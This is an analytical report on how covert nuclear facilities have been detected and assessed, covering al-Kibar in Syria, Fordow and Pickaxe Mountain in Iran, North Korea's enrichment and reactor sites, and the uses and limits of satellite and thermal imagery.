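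Two magazine articles give different accounts of how Israel obtained the photographs of al-Kibar. *The Story of "Operation Orchard"* (Erich Follath and Holger Stark, Der Spiegel, 2009) reports that agents of Mossad, Israel's foreign intelligence service, accessed a Syrian official's computer in a London hotel in late 2006 and found hundreds of photographs. *The Silent Strike* (David Makovsky, The New Yorker, 2012) reports that they broke into the Vienna home of Ibrahim Othman, the head of Syria's atomic energy commission, in March 2007 and copied about three dozen. Both articles rely on sources that readers cannot check. Makovsky's date and number fit the American briefing better, although he and his sources could have read the transcript by 2012. The most credible part of the story is the point on which the articles agree, that the photographs came from a Syrian official's files. This would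 explain why they followed the construction so closely.

A third account, that an Iranian defector tipped off the West, is weaker. Bowen and colleagues cite a 2009 Associated Press report for it. The defector usually named, Ali Reza Asgari, disappeared from Istanbul around the beginning of 2007, more than a year after the Americans had started looking at Deir ez-Zor. He may have confirmed a suspicion, but he cannot have prompted the American search.

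### Low confidence in a weapons program

The agencies gave President Bush four judgements, each with a level of confidence. They had high confidence that the building was a reactor and that Syria and North Korea had cooperated on nuclear matters for a decade. At the time of the strike they had medium confidence that North Koreans were helping to build this particular reactor, but their confidence rose because of what the two countries did afterwards. They had only low confidence that the reactor was part of a nuclear weapons program.

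The officials nevertheless believed that the reactor was meant for weapons, because they saw no other sensible use for it. It could not supply electricity and was less suitable for research than facilities Syria already had. The Nuclear Threat Initiative gives Yongbyon's power as 25 megawatts, and a reactor of that size makes very roughly one significant quantity of plutonium a year. But a weapons program also needs fuel for the reactor, a reprocessing plant, and people working on the bomb itself, and the agencies had found none of these. When a reporter objected that the reactor made no sense without a reprocessing plant, one official agreed. Another reporter asked where the uranium would come from, and the officials had nothing they could share.

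The officials used "low confidence" to mean that they had little direct evidence, and one of them insisted that it did not mean they were less sure. The distinction is defensible, but most people who hear that an agency has low confidence in a claim will conclude that the claim is doubtful. On the same day, the White House's *Statement by the Press Secretary* (2008) cited "good reason to believe" that the reactor was not for peaceful purposes, which sounds much firmer. *Water supply to the Syrian bombed site* (Kelley, 2015) applies the phrase to the wrong claim, stating that American intelligence had low confidence that the building was a reactor, which is the opposite of what the officials said.

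Even a very sharp photograph of a reactor vessel could not raise the fourth level of confidence much, because the missing evidence concerned other buildings, which might have been anywhere in Syria or might not have existed yet.

### The strike and the inspectors

Shortly after midnight on 6 September 2007, Israeli aircraft dropped 17 tons of explosives on the building, according to an account that Oleson quotes. Syria had not yet loaded any fuel. Israel did not officially admit the raid until 2018.

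Syria denied that the building was nuclear and quickly began removing it. Crews worked at night or under tarpaulins, and cut openings in the ruin, probably to take out heavy equipment. By late October they had covered the site with earth. They later put a light metal building on top and began a pipeline from the pumps to a water-treatment plant a few kilometres away, which gave the pump house an innocent purpose. The clearance made it much harder to prove that the building had been nuclear. It was suspicious but not proof in itself, because a government with a conventional military secret might also have cleared the ruins.

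Davenport writes in *Syria Declares Newly Discovered Nuclear Materials to IAEA* (2026) that Syria refused the IAEA's first request to inspect the site in 2008. Inspectors made a single visit that June. According to the Jewish Policy Center, an American think tank, they found pumping equipment adequate for a reactor and a significant number of particles of processed natural uranium. Syria said the particles came from Israel's missiles, a poor explanation, since weapons that contain uranium normally use depleted uranium. In 2011 the IAEA concluded that the building was "very likely" a reactor, and its board found Syria in breach of its safeguards agreement. Syria had a duty to declare the reactor while it was under construction, so al-Kibar, unlike Natanz in 2002, was a covert facility in the strict sense.

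The case then made little progress for more than a decade. In 2024, the last year of Bashar al-Assad's rule, inspectors took samples at three other locations they suspected were linked to the reactor, and in 2025 the agency reported uranium particles from one of them. An IAEA spokesman, quoted in Worthy News' *UN*, said the samples came from one of the three related locations, and Report's *IAEA finds uranium traces in Syria linked to site bombed by Israel* notes that the agency was still planning its visit to the reactor site. Some later reports, including Davenport's, instead place the samples at al-Kibar itself. Some of the particles were consistent with turning uranium ore concentrate into uranium oxide, a step in making fuel. The new Syrian government said it could not explain the particles.

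### The uranium behind the walls

Assad fell in December 2024, and in June 2025 his successors agreed to give the IAEA unrestricted access to four locations, including the reactor site. On 17 July 2026 they wrote to the agency about another site, not on its list, and invited it to inspect whatever nuclear material was there. Rafael Grossi, the director general, went in August. He said his team had to "tear down walls" and squeeze through narrow passages, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Syrian reactor was configured for nuclear weapons* (2026). About 73 tonnes of natural uranium metal lay behind the walls. Zappei (2026), in *Syria site infrastructure 'consistent with nuclear reactor'*, reports that 55 tonnes were in fuel rods and the rest was scrap and waste.

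A full load for the Yongbyon reactor is about 50 tonnes, so Syria had enough rods to start its own reactor. This answers a question a reporter asked about the uranium 18 years earlier. The IAEA's report of 1 September 2026 also lists a plant in Syria that made the fuel. The Philadelphia Inquirer's *U.N. report finds Syria was building a nuclear reactor in Deir el-Zour* (2026) adds that the agency connects another location with "planned reprocessing activities". These findings greatly narrow two of the gaps behind the low confidence of 2008. Published accounts of the report mention no work on a bomb. Grossi called the reactor's design very efficient for making weapons material but said that "intentions cannot be judged".

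The IAEA learned of the uranium from a letter from the Syrian government, not from satellite images or environmental samples. It is less clear whether Damascus found the uranium itself. A week before Grossi's visit, Axios' *Scoop* (2026) reported that Israel had been watching a store of nuclear material called "Site 99" for two years and had bombed its entrances soon after Assad fell. American officials then raised it with the Syrians, who said they had not known about the material. Site 99 is probably where the uranium was, but Ynetnews' *73 tons of uranium revealed at secret nuclear site in Syria* (2026) points out that reports on the IAEA document do not identify the location as Site 99, and an American official had told Axios that Site 99 held yellowcake, a powder, whereas the inspectors found metal. If it is the same place, Israeli intelligence knew of the uranium well before the IAEA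 did, and nobody has published how it found out.

Private researchers had also looked for al-Kibar's fuel. In 2015 Der Spiegel suggested that it might be at Qusayr, near the Lebanese border. In *Is the facility at Qusayr, Syria an underground nuclear facility?*, Albright, Burkhard and colleagues could not confirm this from commercial satellite imagery or say what the site was for. The Alma Center's *Syria* (2026) says that material the Israeli research centre analysed in August 2023 had identified a "Project 99" at a different site, about 35 kilometres north of Homs. Metal rods stored in boxes behind a wall cannot be identified by satellite, because they are hidden from view and emit no heat or gas.

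At the reactor site, excavators uncovered the cooling works that Syria had buried. The IAEA found them consistent with a nuclear reactor and confirmed its earlier view that the reactor was gas-cooled and graphite-moderated. In early September 2026 the agency was waiting for the results of samples from two other locations, where inspectors had found no nuclear material or equipment. On 9 September its board withdrew its 2011 finding without objection, according to Shafaq News' *Syria ends 15-year IAEA safeguards dispute* (2026). In mid-September Syrian and IAEA experts were still removing parts of the reactor from under reinforced concrete.

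## Enrichment plants in mountains and ordinary buildings: Fordow and after

Syria had to disguise its reactor's outline, bury the cooling works and do without a tall stack. A centrifuge plant has no such features to hide, and because it draws little power, it fits into many kinds of factory. At the rough allowance of one square metre per machine that Albright and Hinderstein used for Natanz, 3,000 centrifuges take up less than half a football pitch. Better machines need even less space. According to The National Interest, Iran's IR-2m centrifuge has three to five times the output of its first model, the IR-1, so 600 to 1,000 IR-2ms could replace 3,000 IR-1s.

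A state can put a covert enrichment plant in an existing building or dig a new space for it. An existing building gives satellites no construction site to photograph, and if it belongs to a working refinery or mill, the lorries won't look unusual. But the site's other workers may notice something and talk about it. A tunnel in a remote mountain has fewer witnesses and some protection from bombs, which is probably why Iran has preferred to dig. However, satellites can see the digging.

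### What tunnelling shows from above

Tunnellers need at least one entrance, or portal, wide enough for their machines, and a road to it. They also have to put the broken rock, or spoil, somewhere. Digging a hall of 3,000 square metres with an eight-metre ceiling removes 24,000 cubic metres of rock. Blasted rock takes up roughly 50 percent more space than solid rock, so the spoil would cover a football pitch to a depth of about five metres. An analyst can estimate the volume of the heap from its outline and shadow, and from that roughly how much space there is underground, but cannot tell from the heap whether that space is one wide hall or a long narrow passage.

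A power line shows that someone plans to use electricity inside. Anti-aircraft batteries are easy to spot from a satellite and suggest that there is a valuable target nearby. The National Interest points out that an owner can avoid this clue by choosing an area that batteries already cover, or by not installing any until someone exposes the site.

All these signs also fit other kinds of tunnel. Paul Brannan, an imagery analyst at ISIS, told Inter Press Service in 2009 that Iran's military had hundreds of similar tunnel sites. If one in several hundred holds centrifuges, an analyst who reported every guarded tunnel as an enrichment plant would be wrong more than 99 per cent of the time. Analysts can easily find tunnels in imagery, but it is very hard to tell what a tunnel is for without another source.

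### Fordow before its disclosure

Fordow lies inside a mountain on a military site near the city of Qom. Commercial satellite images that the IAEA later bought show construction there between 2002 and 2004 and again from 2006, according to UPI (2009). Brannan notes in *Satellite Imagery Narrows Qom Enrichment Facility Construction Start Date* that anyone could see the tunnel entrances in Google Earth images from June 2004 and March 2005. But no private analyst picked them out before governments announced the plant.

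American, British and French intelligence services spent several years looking for a secret enrichment plant in Iran and, as an American official put it, "not surprisingly, we found one". Unnamed officials explained on 25 September 2009 why the services had been looking, in the White House's *Background Briefing by Senior Administration Officials on Iranian Nuclear Facility* (2009). They said that inspectors at Natanz would notice if Iran made bomb-grade uranium there, and that if Iran expelled the inspectors, everybody would conclude that it wanted a bomb. A government that wanted to keep the option of a bomb would therefore build a second plant in secret.

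The services knew from this reasoning what to look for, but not which mountain to look at. The officials refused to say what had led them to the site, which of the three countries found it first, or in what year. They said in the briefing that they had been "watching the construction", presumably with satellites. They also said that they had information "from the very beginning" that Iran intended the site as a covert centrifuge plant. But they said that a facility at an early stage of construction "could have multiple uses", so they can hardly have learned its purpose from early images.

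The officials also knew things that no satellite could have photographed. They said the plant was designed for about 3,000 centrifuges, and their briefing for the IAEA covered the workshops making its equipment and how Iran had decided to build it. Agents, intercepted messages, stolen documents and purchasing records could each have supplied some of this. Reporters repeatedly asked about faulty intelligence, with Iraq in mind, so the officials had a motive to make their case sound stronger than it was. Inspectors soon confirmed the number of centrifuges, at least.

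The governments kept quiet for years because they feared that Iran would give the half-built tunnel an innocent explanation. They wanted to wait until the plant was unmistakably meant for centrifuges. Barack Obama learned of it as president-elect, and in the summer of 2009 his administration asked the three countries' services to prepare a joint presentation. By then or soon afterwards, they discovered that Iran knew the plant had been detected.

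In a letter to the IAEA on Monday, 21 September, Iran mentioned a "pilot-scale enrichment plant" to enrich uranium to 5 per cent and promised more information at an appropriate time. On Thursday the three services briefed the agency in Vienna, and on Friday the American, British and French leaders, Obama, Gordon Brown and Nicolas Sarkozy, announced the plant at a summit in Pittsburgh. The Arms Control Association's *Secret Iranian Enrichment Facility Revealed* adds that the allies had planned to disclose it early in their talks with Iran. By writing first, Iran could claim that it had declared the plant voluntarily, and an Iranian official told Reuters that Iran would not have reported a covert plant. But if the American account is right, Iran wrote only because it knew that others had found the plant.

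Brannan records in *Qom Gas Centrifuge Uranium Enrichment Site in Iran May Have Been Re-Purposed* that ISIS identified the site on commercial imagery on the day of the announcement. The old images became useful within hours once the institute knew there was an underground centrifuge plant near Qom.

Inspectors arrived about a month later, and Iran let them into every area. According to World Nuclear News' *Safeguards frustration*, they found a centrifuge plant in an advanced state of construction, with equipment to support up to 3,000 machines and no nuclear material. The inspection did not establish what Iran intended to use the plant for.

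American officials argued that Fordow was too small to fuel power stations but about the right size to produce material for one or two bombs a year. The figures that Albright and Hinderstein used for Natanz support this. By those figures, three bombs require about 10,000 SWU, so 3,000 machines could supply one or two bombs a year if each produced between 1.1 and 2.2 SWU a year, a modest output. Even at the higher rate, the plant would need about 15 years to enrich one year's fuel for a 1,000-megawatt power station.

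Iran said Fordow would keep enrichment going if Natanz were attacked, according to the Los Angeles Times (2009). Fordow looks far too small as a reserve for the 50,000 centrifuges planned at Natanz, but more reasonable as a reserve for the 8,000 or so installed there in 2009, only half of which were enriching uranium. The fear of attack was also borne out in June 2025, when American aircraft bombed both plants. Fordow's size therefore makes a weapons purpose likely but doesn't rule out Iran's explanation.

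### When Iran had to declare the plant

In 2003 Iran accepted the stricter reporting rule of 1992, which it had earlier refused. In March 2007 Iran announced that it no longer considered itself bound by the rule and would go back to giving 180 days' notice before nuclear material arrived. Fordow contained no nuclear material in September 2009, and Iran did not expect to start it until 2011, so the letter came well before the older rule's deadline.

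Iran also said that the project began after it withdrew from the stricter rule. Its atomic energy chief, Ali Akbar Salehi, first said construction began in 2008. In an October 2009 letter to the IAEA, Iran changed this to the second half of 2007, when the military handed over the tunnel, according to the Arms Control Association's *IAEA Rebukes Iran Over Secret Facility*.

The IAEA replied that a state cannot withdraw from the rule on its own, because both parties must agree to any change. If so, it does not matter when Iran started building. The American officials added that Iran had started before March 2007 and was therefore in breach even under its own view of the law.

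Satellite images could test only the American argument, and they did not settle it. Brannan's images show that construction of the enrichment plant began between January 2006 and June 2007, which includes the month of Iran's withdrawal. The IAEA's images show work resuming in 2006, but Iran could answer that the military was digging for its own purposes. Iranian officials also said they had changed the number of centrifuges in each cascade (a group joined by pipes) to fit the tunnel, which they presented as a sign that it was originally meant for something else. Brannan concluded in 2009 that the site had probably begun as an ordinary military tunnel, and that the atomic energy organisation took it over some time after March 2005.

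The stricter rule is also hard to apply because it depends on when Iran decided to build, which satellite images cannot show. The Institute for Science and International Security's *New Satellite Image Further Narrows Fordow Construction Start Date* points out that Iran could have made the decision, and done much of the design work, at any time before construction became visible, so it calls for Iran to hand over documents.

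The IAEA has the stronger legal argument, because a reporting duty would be useless if a state could cancel it whenever it had something to hide. By that argument, Fordow was a covert facility in the strict sense.

### The photograph in the archive

Israel seized part of Iran's nuclear archive in early 2018. The seized material included a photograph of support buildings for a centrifuge plant, connected with a project code-named Al Ghadir. A monograph from the Foundation for Defense of Democracies in Washington (FDD, 2019) identifies this project as Fordow and uses geographical evidence to date the photograph to 2004 or earlier. Al Ghadir belonged to the Amad Plan, Iran's program of the early 2000s to make five nuclear weapons for missiles. According to FDD, the archive shows that construction began as early as 2002 and that the plant was to enrich uranium to more than 90 per cent, enough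 for one or two weapons a year.

If this is right, Brannan misread the tunnels of 2004 and 2005, though reasonably, since Iran had many similar ones. In 2009 New Paradigms Forum's *More Iranian Safeguards Violations* had already treated 2002 as the start of Fordow, and criticised the IAEA for accepting Iran's name for it, the Fordow *Fuel* Enrichment Plant. The satellite images dated the digging correctly but fitted both readings equally well, and analysts needed stolen papers to learn what the tunnels were for.

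The archive also seriously weakens Iran's legal case. If Iran was already building an enrichment plant in 2002, it should have reported the plant when it accepted the stricter rule in 2003, four years before it claimed to have withdrawn from that rule.

This evidence calls for caution because Israel chose what to show from the archive and FDD is a long-standing critic of Iran's nuclear program. The documents also describe a plan from the early 2000s. American intelligence agencies believe Iran halted its organised weapons work in late 2003, which fits the pause in construction at Fordow in 2004. Iran may have resumed the project in 2006 with the same aim or a different one, and the earlier documents cannot show which.

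### Two halls in North Korea

North Korea put its first known centrifuge plant in an ordinary building. On 12 November 2010, engineers at Yongbyon let Siegfried Hecker, a former director of the Los Alamos weapons laboratory in the United States, look down from an upper floor on what they said were 2,000 centrifuges. Workers had once made reactor fuel in the building, which IAEA inspectors knew well before North Korea expelled them in April 2009. North Korea then emptied it, installed the centrifuges and put on a new blue roof. Yongbyon was among the most closely photographed nuclear sites in the world, and the roof was clearly visible, but outside researchers learned what was under it only when Hecker published his account.

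Hecker's hosts told him that the plant could do 8,000 SWU a year, or four per machine, and that it made low-enriched uranium for a small power reactor under construction nearby. He had only a few minutes at the windows and could not check whether the machines were running, but he could see that North Korea had far more centrifuges than outsiders had expected. It seemed very unlikely that its engineers had gone from an empty hall to 2,000 working machines in 19 months without practising somewhere else.

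Researchers later proposed Kangson, on the outskirts of Pyongyang, as that other place. In July 2018 *The Diplomat* and researchers at the Middlebury Institute published the location of a large hall there, which American intelligence had reportedly been watching for more than a decade. The hall stands above ground in a walled compound and could be mistaken for a factory. In 2020 Olli Heinonen, a former head of safeguards at the IAEA, argued that it lacked some of the equipment an enrichment plant needs and was more likely a workshop for centrifuge parts.

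In September 2024 North Korean state media published photographs of the country's leader, Kim Jong Un, walking between rows of centrifuges, without saying where he was. The IAEA judged that the interior was consistent with the building at Kangson, and in 2025 it called Kangson an enrichment plant and reported signs that it was still operating. North Korea had kept the plant secret and no inspector has been inside, so the best evidence for what the building holds is the propaganda photographs, matched with satellite images of the outside.

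Analysts have since compared other suspected enrichment buildings with Kangson. In June 2025 Grossi drew attention to a new building at Yongbyon with similar dimensions and features. *Suspected Uranium Enrichment Building at Yongbyon Complete* (2026), from the Center for Strategic and International Studies in Washington, reports that North Korea had finished it by April 2026. The building has cooling units, generators and fuel tanks, and stands 480 metres from the laboratory where North Korea separates plutonium. Many buildings have generators and cooling units, so the likeness to Kangson and the position inside a nuclear centre are better reasons for suspicion. Both depend on what analysts already knew about Kangson and Yongbyon.

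### Pickaxe Mountain

Iran itself announced the tunnels at Pickaxe Mountain (Kuh-e Kolang Gaz La). After saboteurs wrecked a centrifuge workshop at Natanz in 2020, Salehi said that Iran would build a replacement inside the mountain, about two kilometres from the enrichment plant. Outsiders have known the location from the start and have six years of images, but they still cannot tell what Iran has put inside.

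*New Satellite Imagery Analysis Reveals an Uptick in 2026 Construction Activity* (Bermudez and two CSIS colleagues, 2026) is the most thorough public study. It uses a long series of radar images from Sentinel-1, a European satellite. The radar measures how strongly its pulses bounce back from the ground. Smooth desert looks dark, while walls, buildings and compacted roads look bright, so a change in brightness can reveal new building or heavier use of a road. The study compares the radar series with ordinary photographs, including sharp commercial ones from 9 July and 9 August 2026.

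OKDIARIO's *Ni las bombas ni el acuerdo con EEUU lo han frenado* (2026), a Spanish press account of the study, describes three phases. Iran excavated and did the initial building from 2020 to April 2024. The site was then much quieter until January 2026, although CSIS compared images from June and September 2025 and found that Iran had put a security wall around the whole perimeter and extended two portals under gravel and sand. Since January 2026, traffic has been heavy on all the internal roads at once. Workers have raised and reinforced the portals, paved roads, and flattened or removed the heaps of spoil. Crews usually clear away spoil once most of the digging is done, so the researchers think Iran is now probably fitting out the interior.

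Published estimates put the tunnels 80 to 100 metres below the surface, deeper than the roughly 60 metres that the heaviest American bunker-busting bomb can penetrate by CSIS's figures. But the estimates come from measuring the spoil, and CSIS warns that spoil cannot be used to tell whether a tunnel goes down, up or straight ahead.

The main dispute is whether Pickaxe Mountain holds centrifuges. Norman, Peled and Ward's *Israel Believes Iran Moved Nuclear Centrifuges into Pickaxe Mountain* (2026) reported in July that Israeli intelligence believed Iran had moved thousands there after the war of June 2025. The CSIS researchers could neither confirm this nor rule it out, as CP24's *Surge in construction at suspected Iran nuclear site* (2026) also reports. But they found reasons to doubt that the site can enrich uranium yet: construction continues, there is no strong inner security, and only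 construction vehicles seem to come and go. The Institute for Science and International Security's *Update on Iran's Mountain Facilities South of the Natanz Enrichment Plant* (2025) also judged that the site was not operational in June 2025.

These reasons are weak evidence against the Israeli claim, which is only that the machines are in the mountain. A centrifuge in a crate needs no cooling, power supply or operators, and from above, a covered lorry carrying crates looks much like one carrying building materials. Satellites also photograph the site only at intervals, so they could easily miss a delivery. Israel may have conclusive evidence from an agent or an intercept, but it has published nothing that outsiders could test. The claim may well be right, though it came from a government at war with Iran, shortly before President Trump threatened to bomb the mountain.

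CSIS thinks the tunnels could hold the assembly plant Iran announced, a plant for enriching its roughly 440 kilograms of 60-per-cent uranium to weapon grade, or workshops to replace the conversion and metalworking capacity it lost when the United States bombed Isfahan. The same portals and roads would serve all three, so images of them cannot show which one Iran intends.

Inspectors could establish in an afternoon what is happening inside Pickaxe Mountain, but Iran has never let them in. In September, Grossi said that the IAEA saw signs of movement around the site but had no concrete information about activity inside, according to Ynet's *IAEA detects new activity at Iran's fortified Pickaxe Mountain nuclear site* (2026).

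Iran declared a new enrichment plant at Isfahan on 12 June 2025, and IAEA inspectors were due to visit the next day, when the bombing began. According to a confidential IAEA report of 13 November 2026, quoted in CNA's *IAEA increasingly concerned about Iranian enrichment plant, its report says* (2026), the agency still does not know the plant's exact location or whether it contains nuclear material. Diplomats believe the plant is in a tunnel complex that satellites have photographed many times.

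Iran has started another tunnel site near Behjatabad, halfway between Isfahan and Pickaxe Mountain. Cook (2026), in *Images show mystery site near Pickaxe Mountain as Trump makes Iran threat*, describes images from 24 November with at least four active tunnel entrances, several checkpoints and a perimeter wall. ISIS traces the first visible work to December 2025 and does not rule out a nuclear purpose. Sam Lair of the Foreign Policy Research Institute thinks that it could be a missile base, because the entrances resemble those of other bases, but that it is too early to be sure. Fordow's tunnels had been visible for at least five years before anyone outside government noticed them. Analysts noticed this site within a year, but they are no better able to say what it is for.

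On 26 November Trump said that the United States would "absolutely hit Pickaxe Mountain" if it resumed its strikes, but that it had not seen "any real activity there" (Rai, 2026, *US could hit Iran's Pickaxe Mountain nuclear site if strikes resume*). Iran also says there is no nuclear activity in the mountain. Both statements can be true even if construction continues and centrifuges are stored in crates underground.

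## Heat and electricity as evidence

Photographs of Pickaxe Mountain show portals, roads and lorries, but not whether any machines are running inside. Nearly all the energy a running plant uses ends up as heat, and a satellite can measure the warmth of a roof or a river without anyone's permission. This works well for some kinds of plant and hardly at all for others, mainly because they release different amounts of heat.

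### From radiation to temperature

At everyday temperatures, a surface emits infrared radiation most strongly at wavelengths near 10 micrometres (thousandths of a millimetre), about 20 times the wavelength of visible light. The intensity of this radiation rises with the fourth power of the absolute temperature, so warming a surface from 15 °C to 16 °C increases it by only about 1.4 per cent.

Analysts have to correct for the surface and the air when they convert radiation into temperature. Water emits nearly the maximum possible radiation for its temperature, but bare metal emits far less, so a bare metal roof looks colder than it is. Water vapour in the air absorbs some of the radiation and emits some of its own. *Assessing Yongbyon Reactor Operations Using Landsat Thermal Infrared Satellite Imagery* (Ha, Jeong and Koh, 2024) compares four ways of making the conversion. The simplest ignores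 both effects and can be wrong by 6 °C. The best compares radiation at two neighbouring wavelengths, which the air absorbs differently, and is accurate to about 1.1 °C.

Thermal images are much coarser than photographs. Any telescope blurs its images, and the blur grows with the wavelength. A telescope that can separate objects half a metre apart in visible light can only separate objects at least ten metres apart at 10 micrometres. Designers also use large pixels to collect enough radiation for a precise measurement. Landsat 8 and 9, whose images are free, have thermal pixels 100 metres wide, and one of them passes over a given site every eight days.

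Satellites that work in the mid-wave infrared, at 3 to 5 micrometres, get sharper images, but by day they also pick up reflected sunlight. South Korea's KOMPSAT-3A has a resolution of 5.5 metres, according to Pabian. HotSat-1, which belonged to the British company SatVu and failed in December 2023, had a resolution of up to 3.5 metres, according to the European Space Agency (ESA). Its successor, HotSat-2, has the same resolution and entered commercial service on 29 June 2026, according to SatNews' *SatVu Initiates Commercial Operations for HotSat-2 Thermal Satellite* (2026), which relays the company's announcement.

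A sensor records a single value for each pixel, the average of everything in it. A vent ten metres square and 20 °C warmer than its surroundings would cover one per cent of a Landsat pixel and raise the average by about 0.2 °C, much less than the usual difference between a field and a car park. The same vent would fill several 3.5-metre pixels and show its full temperature.

The sun causes most of the confusion. Landsat crosses North Korea at about 11:15 in the morning, when dark roofs and dry sand have been warming up for hours. Pabian gives the example of a walled triangle of sand at a naval base near San Diego, which has a hot centre on a processed Landsat image, just like a heated building. The sand was probably equally warm all over, and the software that smoothed the coarse pixels created the hot centre. Night images avoid most of this confusion. A warm outflow is easiest to see in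 winter, when the river is cold.

### How much heat a plant gives off

A reactor with a thermal power of 25 megawatts, about the size of the one at al-Kibar, can get rid of its heat by warming river water by 10 °C. Warming a cubic metre of water by one degree takes about 4.19 million joules, so the reactor needs:

25,000,000 W ÷ (4,190,000 J × 10) ≈ 0.6 cubic metres of water a second

If the river carries 30 cubic metres a second, the discharged heat warms it by only 0.2 °C once the water has mixed. *Uranium Signatures*, a technical reference page, describes a rise of around 0.1 °C in a modest river as detectable, but this is optimistic for Landsat, given the errors that Ha and colleagues describe. Analysts have a better chance of detecting the plume near the outlet, before it mixes. An operator could weaken the plume by pumping more water, but limiting the rise to 1 °C would take 6 cubic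 metres a second, and satellites could photograph the much bigger pumps and pipes needed.

Enrichment releases far less heat. One significant quantity of highly enriched uranium takes about 5,000 SWU. (The figures for Natanz, 10,000 SWU for three bombs, imply less uranium in each.) Dividing a year's electricity by the 8,760 hours in a year gives the average power:

| Method | Electricity per SWU | Average power for 5,000 SWU a year |
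|---|---|---|
| Gaseous diffusion | About 2,400 kWh | 1,400 kW |
| Iran's IR-1 centrifuge (rough estimate) | About 260 kWh | 150 kW |
| Modern centrifuges | 50–100 kWh | 30–60 kW |

The National Academies' example of a 300-kilowatt plant making ten significant quantities a year supports the bottom row, because it works out at about 53 kWh per SWU and 30 watts per machine. The IR-1 estimate also assumes 30 watts per machine, but only about one SWU a year. The IR-1 is an older machine and may well draw more, but even at twice the power, an IR-1 plant would need only 300 kilowatts.

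The diffusion plants that states actually built were far larger than the one in the table, and each million SWU of annual capacity takes about 270 megawatts. Zhang and von Hippel (2000), in *Using Commercial Imaging Satellites to Detect the Operation of Plutonium-Production Reactors*, showed that even Landsat 5, launched in 1984, could detect the warm roofs of large diffusion plants in operation. They wanted to check that a state had shut down a plant it had promised to close, a plant whose location was already known.

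A centrifuge hall with one 30-watt machine per square metre gives off 30 watts per square metre, while the midday sun can deliver 1,000. If all that heat escaped through the roof, it might keep the roof two or three degrees warmer on a calm night, but so might ordinary heating in a badly insulated workshop. Electricity use reveals little either, since 30 to 60 kilowatts is only the average consumption of roughly 70 to 140 western European homes. Centrifuges run day and night, so a meter might show oddly steady consumption for a supposed warehouse. But a cold store would look similar, and a foreign analyst would first have to obtain the electricity company's records.

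### The reactors at Yongbyon

Yongbyon is a good place to test thermal imagery because outsiders know what most of the buildings are for but can no longer go inside. Its older 25-megawatt reactor is the one al-Kibar resembled, and its newer light-water reactor is designed for 100 megawatts. Both take cooling water from the Kuryong River and return it warmer.

Analysts mostly rely on water and steam visible in ordinary photographs. The IAEA's *Application of Safeguards in the Democratic People's Republic of Korea* (2024) lists eleven stops of a few days each and one of up to 26 days at the older reactor over the preceding year. A trickle of water does not prove that a reactor is running, because used fuel keeps producing heat after shutdown. *North Korea's Yongbyon Nuclear Scientific Research Center* (2018), from 38 North, an American website that monitors the country, gave this explanation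 for a small outflow. The signs are clearer in winter. *Thermal Imagery Analysis of Continued Activity at Yongbyon*, from CSIS's Beyond Parallel project on Korea, reports that in early 2022 the river was frozen except for a semicircle of open water around the discharge pipe.

The newer reactor was harder to judge. A strong, almost continuous outflow of water began in October 2023. When melted ice and steam appeared at the outlet in cold weather that December, the IAEA concluded that the water was warm and that the reactor had reached criticality, a self-sustaining chain reaction. Ha and colleagues write that the agency also used thermal images to identify the warm water.

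38 North's *North Korea's Pursuit of an ELWR* (2024) was more cautious. It used images taken in HotSat-1's last weeks, from October to December 2023. The older reactor building and its turbine hall were clearly hot, and warm water flowed from the reactor's outlet. The newer reactor had an even stronger plume of warm water, but its dome was surprisingly cool. The dome's concrete, about 0.9 metres thick, could explain only part of this. 38 North thought the reactor might be running at low power, or engineers might be testing the cooling system with water from a temporary oil heater.

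A heater could explain a short test, but not months of warm discharge. If the outflow was one cubic metre a second and 5 °C warmer than the river, the heater would have had to supply about 21 megawatts, burning more than 40 tonnes of oil a day. The IAEA's explanation was therefore more likely from the start, and it fits later events. Rafael Grossi said in November 2025 that the reactor had run stably until early August and had probably been shut down since. *Imagery Update of Activities at North Korea's Yongbyon Site* (Burkhard and Bridges, 2025) found no water discharge, which agrees with a shutdown.

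The older reactor's plume can drift down to the newer one's intake, so some of the heat at the newer outlet may come from the older reactor. Ha and colleagues therefore measured the difference between intake and outflow temperatures on five Landsat images. The outflow was 2.2 to 2.8 °C warmer than the intake on the two days with visible discharge, and 0.45 to 1.4 °C warmer on the three days without it. This is the expected pattern, but each difference could be wrong by 2.2 °C because both temperatures are uncertain.

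The longest public test is Beyond Parallel's *Enhancing Understanding of Yongbyon Through Thermal Imagery*, which compares 29 Landsat images from January 2022 to March 2024 with other reports of what was running. Strong heat appeared at the reactors or in the river in eight months, always when at least one reactor was reportedly operating. In seven other months the heat was weak although a reactor was running, and in February 2023 there was no sign of it. Beyond Parallel concludes that strong heat is good evidence of operation, but that its absence is little evidence of a shutdown.

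The second half of this conclusion is well supported, but the first rests on few cases, because the older reactor rarely stopped and the study describes only three images taken during or near a reported stoppage. In one January image, the river also looked hot just south of the reactors, probably because the sun had warmed exposed rocks and sand.

North Korea may now be hiding some of the heat. In the summer of 2025 it refurbished the older reactor's walls and roof. The Seoul news site Daily NK reports that thermal images have since shown no heat there, although cooling water still flows, and infers that the new cladding is insulation. On 21 December, it reports, the building appeared colder than the frozen river, while ice was melting along the bank. Insulation is plausible, but Landsat had also failed to detect the running reactor in February 2023, more than two years before the refurbishment.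 Cladding cannot hide the operation in any case, because nearly all of the reactor's 25 megawatts of heat goes into the river.

### Reprocessing and enrichment at Yongbyon

The Radiochemical Laboratory, where North Korea separates plutonium, gets its steam from a plant about 500 metres away. Smoke or steam from that plant's stack is the main visible sign of activity, but the laboratory also needs steam for treating waste and maintenance. In 2021 the steam plant ran longer than maintenance usually requires, but 38 North's *North Korea's Yongbyon Nuclear Complex* (2021) could not establish whether workers were separating plutonium. The IAEA attributed the steam in 2023 to waste treatment or maintenance. Kobayashi (2026), in *Satellite Image Analysis*, concludes from periodic steam since January 2026 that a new reprocessing plant in China's Gansu province has probably started operating. That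 may be right, but engineers also need steam to test a plant before putting used fuel into it.

Thermal images can show heat at the laboratory itself. 38 North's *Checks and Balances* (2016) found concentrated heat there in spring 2016 that had been absent a year earlier, which was consistent with other reports of reprocessing. 38 North's *North Korea's Yongbyon Facility* (2017) used ten Landsat 7 images from ten months, none taken at night, to infer at least two previously unknown reprocessing campaigns, as The Japan Times (2017) reported.

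Beyond Parallel's later results give good reason to doubt such inferences. It lists 16 months of strong heat and 10 of weak heat at the laboratory, and 12 strong and 14 weak months at the centrifuge plant. A United Nations panel judged that the centrifuge plant ran continuously from at least February 2022 to February 2024, so its heat should have been fairly steady. But at both sites the heat was weak every December, January and February, when a heated building should stand out most. Most of the signal was therefore probably sunshine on dark roofs, even though the researchers had adjusted the images for the season.

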